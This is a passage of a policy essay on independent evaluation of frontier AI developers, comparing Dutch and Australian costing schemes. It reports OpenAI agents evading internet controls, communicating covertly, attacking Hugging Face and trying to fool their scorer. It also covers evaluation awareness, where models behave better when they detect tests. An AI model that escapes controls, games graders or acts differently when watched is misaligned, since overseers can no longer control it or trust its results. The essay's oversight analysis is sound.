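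Because the scores rely on public information, a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it never published what it did. The gap between the two groups is also hard to interpret, because the first group included the largest developers, which had the most staff for this work and the most reason to publicise it.

AI companies made a second round of promises in May 2024, at a summit with governments in Seoul. They undertook to publish plans for managing severe risks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing those risks. By the next summit, in Paris in early 2025, Anthropic counted commitments from more than 16 companies. It welcomed them but said that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans and make the risks easier to measure, including through third-party evaluators.

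### Testing before release

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models by agreement with the developers.

OpenAI described its outside testing in a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Asked whether it had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model, and from whom, OpenAI named the two government institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For its o3 model, the testers received early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and the final release candidates. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, "where possible and relevant".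 So OpenAI chose the private testers and decided how much of their work its own documents would include. These answers are OpenAI's own and were not checked as part of the questionnaire.

OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to test whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive or evade its overseers, help plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Government testing has had critics, including Transformer, which titled an April 2026 newsletter *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI was reportedly about to get a new director, Chris Fall, at that time.

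METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the widest access of any private tester and is funded by donations. It says on its website, in *Featured Research*, that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

In early 2026 METR tried a broader examination that covered whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. The companies also shared unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then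 a public one after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so a company's absence from a later edition would be easy to notice.

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, which deals with the danger that AI might speed up its own development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them. The review is good evidence that METR could publish criticism of a company that had invited it in, at least when the criticism concerned a weak argument and not a secret.

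Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out the main reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release can miss a good deal. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model cannot see. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants the deeper access it argues for, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But events at OpenAI that summer supported its case.

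### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when run as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so no test before release would have covered it.

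OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. The second time, OpenAI asked them back to give them a fuller set of records after they had pointed out gaps.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

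OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR paraphrased others and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, which METR had not seen. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters the company had still not disclosed.

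METR took no payment for this work but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It used that much partly because the researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

The more serious pressure on METR was the concern that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. METR acknowledged in a footnote that this had influenced its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its claims and conclusions. Readers cannot tell what those judgement calls changed, and an investigator with a right to enter would have had less reason to make them.

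METR later called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Only part of this had been possible during six days at OpenAI.

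### Amodei's pledge and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. As a first step he wanted every leading developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do the same.

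Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. He argued that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close social ties to the people it would be checking. METR disclosed some of those ties, and also that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. Gyges thought METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves under the rules for accountants.

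His argument about authority is the strongest of the three, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. The social ties matter too, but METR's published criticism of Anthropic's February report weakens the idea that those ties kept METR quiet.

Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. In the one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to put a committee of independent board members in charge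 of the whole system. The external auditor reports to that committee. None of the four promises requires publishing what the auditor finds.

Companies also choose their own auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no common auditor and there is no single testing method. The signatories will meet to develop standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures will become law.

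Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, two Palantir executives and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir were among the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Only five of the 16 signed in 2026, though many of the others do not build the most advanced models and had less reason to.

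### What the companies had done by November

Before Anthropic could give METR access, the two had to agree on what METR could publish. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work.

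*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the arrangement. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

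METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

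The other evaluator that Anthropic named is Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner. Anthropic will pay for the work, which Accenture will do through its AI business, Faculty. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits, but they have to find the money elsewhere, and there may not be enough for every developer.

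#### The redacted reports of 5 November

METR published two more reports on Anthropic on 5 November. They show how much a right to redact can matter, but not how the embedded team works in practice, because they came from a project that began before Amodei's pledge. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the finding that progress on benchmarks over the past year matched that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

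Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence was missing. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of them. A second opinion from outside would be most useful in such cases.

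Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since the redactions protect its lead. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor.

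The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August edition. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In this report METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, and again disagreed openly with the company.

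#### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI took longer. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot settle who was right without the internal evidence, but if staff do fear such contact, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less.

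On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers in secret, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

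Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, so an employee's account that no document supports could stay out of the reports. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

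Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, has a different role. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of the findings along the way. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work.

He welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and the wording supports his argument. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs, whereas Altman had promised to match the ongoing, employee-like access that Amodei had described. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for much less. They could still be a first step towards Altman's pledge, since OpenAI calls them a first phase.

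### Compulsory measures

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, Amodei argued that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. According to The Decoder, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, as the US aviation regulator can with an aircraft. The US has no such federal system for AI.

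Until then, Anthropic had backed transparency measures only at the state level: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The Illinois measure, which provides for annual audits from 2028, is the clearest American example of outside scrutiny that a developer could not decline. An annual audit could establish whether a company's controls exist and whether its staff follow them, but it would probably be less useful for catching fast-moving incidents. The agents at OpenAI took only three days to go from their first messages to an attack on another company.

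The Californian bill SB 813 would have the state recognise private bodies that verify the safety of AI developers, and another, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state. Such rules address a gap in the White House accord, which lets each company decide who counts as independent. They would not by themselves require a company to give an auditor access.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Unlike METR, it can fine developers, including those that refuse an evaluation, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

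These powers apply to models that companies place on the European market. It is doubtful how far they apply to a model that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to let METR study how that model behaved.

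## Would the Dutch or Australian arrangement work for AI developers?

Writers on AI oversight have borrowed ideas from many fields, but none appears to have proposed manifesto costing as a model for examining developers. The comparison below is based on what happened in the Netherlands and Australia, and nobody has tried the arrangement on an AI company.

The nearest published proposal comes from Policy Exchange, a British think tank. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, it wants an Office for Superintelligence that works like the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The new office would advise public bodies and audit how well the government has prepared for AI, but it would not examine developers. The OBR also checks the government's performance against the government's own fiscal rules, according to the Institute for Government's *Office for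 Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, and that would be a better model for monitoring developers. An AI examiner could check each company against its own safety rules, as METR has begun to do with Anthropic's risk reports.

Other writers look to different fields for models. *Beyond Training* (2026), on monitoring AI systems in use, draws on money laundering rules, the monitoring of medicines already on sale, and aviation safety reporting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) examines the common comparison with nuclear technology. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* discusses rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until it was abolished in the 1990s. That would help legislators understand AI, but it would not let anyone see inside the companies.

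*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty older ways of checking other people's decisions, from football referees to bank stress tests. None is a fiscal institution, but the body the paper proposes would resemble one. It would set a deadline, publish each company's account of who can stop a dangerous project, and keep a register of companies that had not answered, but it could not stop anything itself. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

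### The case for copying the Dutch

The number of Dutch parties that had their manifestos costed grew from three in 1986 to ten in 2012 without any law requiring it, and GroenLinks joined because it thought staying out had lost it votes.

AI developers are arguably in a similar position to the Dutch parties of the late 1980s. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed agreements with METR, so one evaluator could describe both in the same format. xAI's absence from METR's early 2026 report was as easy to spot as GroenLinks's absence from the CPB's 1989 report. There are also few leading developers, so a comparison would fit on a page.

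A company with good safety controls would gain from such a report because it now has trouble proving that they are good. Each developer mostly chooses its own tests and describes the results in its own words, so customers can't tell whether a company is careful or just good at describing its work. Even without new legislation, a common report would let careful companies show that their controls are better, and their rivals would then have to explain why they had not taken part.

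Dutch costing had help from circumstances that AI developers may not share, however.

### A common baseline

The CPB can compare parties because it measures them all in money and against the same forecast. AI safety has no common unit. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four meanings of the phrase, from making systems pursue the intended goals to designing institutions that govern the developers. A comparison would have to measure something narrower, such as how much a model helps a beginner plan a dangerous laboratory procedure.

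Even then, the answer depends on what the beginner could do before. Suppose 20 out of 100 beginners succeed with an ordinary search engine. A company releases a model that raises this to 24, and later models raise it to 28, 32 and 36. Each release adds only 4 successes over the previous model, so each company can truthfully say that its product makes little difference, even though the last model adds 16 over the search engine.

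A party that chose its own growth forecast would have the same freedom. An examiner following the Dutch approach would choose one baseline for every company, and would ideally publish both figures. It would also have to give every model the same tools and number of attempts, because stopping tests early makes a model look weaker than it is.

### A date that binds everyone

An election sets the CPB's deadline. No party can start governing before polling day, so a party loses no time by submitting its plans. AI companies, however, choose their own release dates. If one waits twelve weeks for a joint report while a rival goes ahead and sells, only the company that waited loses money.

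In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal law that would limit how long a developer has to wait for an evaluation. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the law would require an evaluation before release, but the evaluation could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead once the deadline had passed. However, an understaffed examiner might run out of time, as the CPB did before the January 2003 election, and the public would get no results.

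Publishing reports on fixed dates would avoid tying the examiner's schedule to any developer's releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the first judgements within eight weeks of a deadline and updates every six months, but six months is a long time in this field. They point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

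They therefore also want each company to publish how long a new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building time shrinks while checking time grows, checking is falling behind. They expect companies to manipulate both numbers, for example by starting the building clock late, and would eventually have the outside supervisor do the timing.

### What the examiner has to see

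The CPB needs little from a party beyond a list of measures, because it has its own models and official data on the Dutch economy. An AI examiner needs access to the product itself, and often to the company's logs and staff. Secrecy is also a bigger problem with AI developers than with parties, because a party has to announce a promise to win votes with it, while a company can profit for months from an internal model that the public has never heard of.

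Taking part is more burdensome for a developer than for a party, because it puts the developer's trade secrets at risk as well as taking up staff time. A heavier burden leads more participants to stay silent. The formula for Dutch parties, based on Grossman and Milgrom's argument, gives the share that stays silent as (2c + 1 − s) / (2 − s), where c is the burden of taking part and s is the share of the audience that distrusts silence.

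| Burden of taking part (c) | Silent if half the audience distrusts silence | Silent if the whole audience does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row no company takes part, however suspicious the audience is. If every company is silent, silence doesn't distinguish one from another, so the audience assumes each is of average quality, 0.5. The best possible company, with a quality of 1, would therefore gain only 0.5 by taking part. Once the burden reaches 0.5, even that company would rather stay out, and a reputational norm cannot start.

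The figures are invented, but the practical lesson is to keep the burden low at the start. Letting companies redact secrets keeps it low but also makes the report less convincing, as METR's November report on Anthropic showed. The Dutch CPB has a better compromise: it keeps its talks with a party secret and then publishes all the results. An AI examiner could do the same with test scores. This would be harder with evidence about how a company trains its models, because that evidence is often what the company wants to keep secret.

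### An audience that punishes silence

In the Netherlands, the audience that mattered seems to have been other politicians, who had to deal with the same parties again after the vote. AI developers have a few audiences of this kind. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system may have to defend its decisions to patients or a regulator, and an insurer would have to pay if something went wrong.

Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that such buyers will prefer suppliers who can show who checked their systems. They concede that this won't happen unless buyers, insurers and investors ask the questions and act on the answers. Otherwise, the first company to open up bears the burden and gets no benefit.

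Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) told a parliamentary committee in *The OBR* that independent fiscal institutions help to reduce government borrowing costs. Investors in government debt evidently value the scrutiny, and lower interest bills give finance ministers a reason to accept it. Cheaper insurance could give AI developers a similar reason to accept monitoring, provided insurers trusted the reports enough to base their prices on them.

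Concern for their reputations has so far put little pressure on AI developers. Wallsten cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 grades for seven leading companies. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company got above a D for planning against threats to humanity's survival. When every company does badly, a customer cannot punish one by moving to another. Refusals to be assessed cause the same problem once they are common, as they were in the Dutch election of 2023. Among six leading developers, three refusals would be enough.

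### Secure money

A fiscal institution depends on money from the governments it examines. The OECD advises that it should ideally be a separate body with its own resources, although a small one may share offices and payroll with a larger independent body such as an audit office. Even Australia's well-respected PBO has struggled because its budget does not keep up with demand.

Government bodies that test AI are younger and less secure. Wallsten writes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported that Australia's new AI Safety Institute would have a fraction of the money its foreign counterparts get, though the minister responsible defended its capability. The British institute sits inside a government department, as the CPB does, so that alone need not make it less independent. But the CPB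 has had eighty years to build a reputation that makes it risky for a minister to interfere.

According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, donations have helped pay for outside assessments but are unpredictable and too small. It proposes that developers pool money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. No single company would then pay its own examiner, but companies as a group could still shrink the fund.

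Rosenbacke and colleagues would also limit any one contributor to 20 per cent of their proposed body's budget and secure two years of funding before the first judgement. The limit means the body needs at least five contributors. If one of the five withdraws after a bad report, the other four can cover only 80 per cent of the budget, and the comparison will have a gap too. A levy required by law would not have this weakness.

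### Models that behave differently in tests

Dutch parties can tailor the lists they submit to what the CPB rewards. Similarly, an AI developer could give the examiner a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. The examiner can catch this fairly easily by buying access to the product and comparing the two, much as readers compare a party's list with its manifesto.

A costed measure stays the same while the CPB studies it, but a model can behave differently if it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness, which doesn't imply consciousness. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Some write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Among models anyone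 can download, larger ones are better at telling the difference, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

Models that write that they are being tested also tend to refuse more harmful requests and get better safety scores. That alone proves little, since a crude request for bomb instructions may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. Experiments provide better evidence. When researchers altered the part of a model's internal activity linked to recognising tests, its willingness to comply with harmful requests also changed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

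Other results point to a smaller effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several, including a 2026 study of reasoning models that anyone can download. In that study, Knecht and colleagues added or removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, and its answers changed little or not at all. In the experiments on specification gaming, it was extremely rare for models to mention being tested.

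These counts are only a lower limit, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. One way to study the hidden cases is to train a model to leave a mark in the code it writes when it detects a test, then look for answers that contain the mark but don't mention testing. There is also some evidence that models can learn about tests during training and behave more safely afterwards without mentioning them.

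The effect therefore seems real in some models and some situations, but its usual size is still unclear. It has already deprived the public of at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

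#### Why the ranking can go wrong

An over-optimistic growth forecast does little to distort a comparison of parties, because it affects them all. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, may affect some models more than others, so it could distort a comparison between them.

Suppose model A responds safely to 90 per cent of risky requests in ordinary use and to 98 per cent when it detects a test, and it detects 60 per cent of the test questions. Its score is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 90 = 94.8 per cent. Model B never detects tests and responds safely to 93 per cent of risky requests in both tests and ordinary use. The report would rank A above B, so a customer who trusted the ranking would choose the model that is less safe in ordinary use.

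Publishing the rules in advance, as the CPB does, could make this worse, because an AI examiner's published test questions could end up in the text that developers use to train the next models. The examiner could instead publish the subjects, the scoring and the pass mark, and keep the questions secret until the next edition replaced them. It would also want transcripts from ordinary use and the developer's own monitoring records, and getting these requires the deeper access that developers are most reluctant to give.

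A report that everyone takes seriously can also narrow what developers care about. Merlo and Leung (2025) argue in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?* that the way British politicians use the OBR may constrain political imagination. BIJ1 made a similar complaint about the CPB. If an AI report covered only biological weapons and cyberattacks, companies would have a reason to move safety staff away from other risks. Changing some of the subjects with each edition would reduce this incentive but make comparisons over time harder.

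### A Dutch-style scheme

An AI version of Charted Choices could take about twelve weeks, one more than the CPB had in 2023.

1. Twice a year the examiner invites every leading developer. It publishes the list of invitations along with the rules and the baseline.
2. Developers accept or decline within two weeks.
3. Each participant gives the examiner access to the most capable model it uses internally and to any model it plans to release in the next six months. It also lists its safety claims.
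4. The examiner spends six weeks testing all the models on the same tasks.
5. Each developer sees its own results in private and may fix problems once. The examiner tests the changed model on new tasks.
6. The examiner publishes one table for all developers on the same day, before any of the planned releases. The table includes the scores from before and after the fixes, and the names of developers that declined or withdrew.

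The last step differs from the Dutch rules of 2023, which let a party withdraw in secret. Secrecy makes it easier to join, but it would let a developer use the exercise as a risk-free private test. Developers might accept the stricter rule if the examiner also published the reason they gave for withdrawing.

Because of the twelve-week wait, the scheme should probably not start until enough developers have agreed to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for a contract that would let outsiders stop a training run or a release. The stops would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, as many treaties do. If four of six developers joined, none of the four would fall behind another member, though all could still fall behind the two that had not joined.

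Under the Dutch arrangement, a large developer that refused to take part would get a blank column in the published comparison, with no other penalty. It could still release its model the same day. Outsiders could test that model through ordinary paid access, much as Wim Suyker costed BBB's plans, but they would learn nothing about the company's internal models. The blank column might also matter little if the product were popular. The PVV refused to have its manifesto costed in 2023 and won the election.

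### An Australian-style scheme

The Australian version would need a law, because it has to cover companies that want no part in it.

1. The law sets a threshold, for example the amount a company spent on computing power for training in the past year. As with the PBO's threshold, an early count would stop anyone from slipping below the line at the last moment.
2. All year round, any developer can ask the examiner for a confidential test, change the model and ask again.
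3. On a fixed date every year, each developer above the threshold lists its most capable models, including internal ones, its published safety commitments and its serious incidents.
4. The examiner adds whatever the company left out, using public statements and other evidence, and explains its additions to the company.
5. A separate team tests the models. Each developer can correct factual mistakes, and the examiner prints its comments unedited.
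6. Within 60 days the examiner publishes a report on every developer above the threshold.

The British AI Security Institute already does something like the second step when it tests systems before public release and helps companies make them safer. The separate team in the fifth step guards against mistakes like the PBO's over departmental costs in 2022.

Few countries have given anyone the duties in the remaining steps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions it studied had an AI safety institute or equivalent, but none of those institutes had the job of monitoring breaches of AI prohibitions. Where the law named an independent monitor, it was always a body that existed for another purpose, such as a court or a market regulator.

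The examiner could also state the limits of its work, as the PBO does. The PBO's 2025 report puts the cost of a promised digital rights regulator at 115.1 million Australian dollars over the forward estimates. According to *Independent Regulator of Digital Rights* (2025), the cost depends heavily on how fast AI spreads, which the office did not estimate. The office also did not judge whether the money would be enough. An AI examiner could likewise report a model's test results without certifying that the model is safe.

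A developer that refused to cooperate would still appear in this report. The examiner could test its products through ordinary paid access, compare its conduct with its published promises, and list everything it had withheld. The comparison with the PBO does not hold for internal models. The PBO can cost the promises of a party that sends it nothing, because the party has already made them in public. To examine internal models that a developer won't share, an AI examiner needs a legal right of access and a penalty for refusal, such as the fines that the European Commission can now impose.

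| If a large developer refuses | Dutch-style scheme | Australian-style scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A blank column with the company's name | A full entry, with a list of what the company withheld |
| Models on sale | Outsiders may test them | The examiner must test them |
| Internal models | Nobody outside sees them | Nobody outside sees them, unless the law gives the examiner a right of access |
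| Penalty | Lost reputation, if anyone minds | Lost reputation, plus a fine if the law provides one |
| When the report appears | Before release | After release, for most models |

Timing is the main weakness of the Australian version. An opinion piece in Accounting Today makes the general objection that disclosure after the fact is only a paper trail, assembled once the trouble has started. That objection applies to Australia's Election Commitments Report. Whether it applies to AI depends on how the company distributes the model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it after a bad report. Once a company lets people download the model, nobody can recall it, and a later report can only warn people.

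### Voluntary norms or legal duties

Supporters of voluntary norms can point out that they work immediately. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that one laboratory could publish next week who in the company can stop a project, without waiting for rivals or for a law. It would disclose how it makes decisions without revealing its technical secrets, and everyone could then ask its competitors to do the same. They see this only as a beginning. The Dutch record supports their optimism that such a practice can start and spread this way.

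The best reply is that voluntary norms are weakest when they matter most, which Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves say of contracts. A company that would lose years of work by stopping can withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its categorical promise not to train models above certain danger levels without proven safeguards. According to Wallsten, it openly cited competitive pressure as a reason. Dutch parties faced nothing comparable, since a bad costing brought a party some embarrassment and perhaps lost it a few seats.

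Some developers support legal duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks the US to require companies to publish test summaries and regular risk reports, and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Obernolte–Trahan bill goes further. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says licensed private verifiers would continuously monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The Cato Institute reports that the bill would also raise the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to $100 million a year.

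The legal approach is limited because a law can require an examination but can't ensure that it is good. The same opinion piece concedes that adequate tests don't exist yet and that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. Wallsten warns that rules written too early can push a fast-moving technology in the wrong direction. Belgium has a milder form of the quality problem, since costing is compulsory there but the results are hard to compare.

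Supporters answer that licensed verifiers would have both a reason and the money to develop better tests. Waiting is also risky. Wallsten himself cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes regulation of a new industry as a race between legislators, who need time to learn, and the industry, which uses that time to gain political influence. The best moment to act may therefore pass before legislators feel ready. A law could also require access and publication now and leave the choice of tests to the examiner, roughly as Australia did with the PBO's report in 2013.

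Some people doubt that outside testing can work at all. They can cite evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently, and Wallsten's point that nobody can test a model exhaustively when its abilities depend on how people use it. The Dutch defence, that rough figures still allow a fair comparison, is weaker for AI models because the errors may differ between them. An overly favourable report could then do harm by reassuring customers and legislators.

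That is a strong argument against certificates of safety, but a weaker one against testing. If models tend to behave better when they detect a test, a good result is less reassuring than it seems, and a bad result is more worrying. Outsiders also do more than set tests. METR drew its findings on the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' own records, not from a test it had set.
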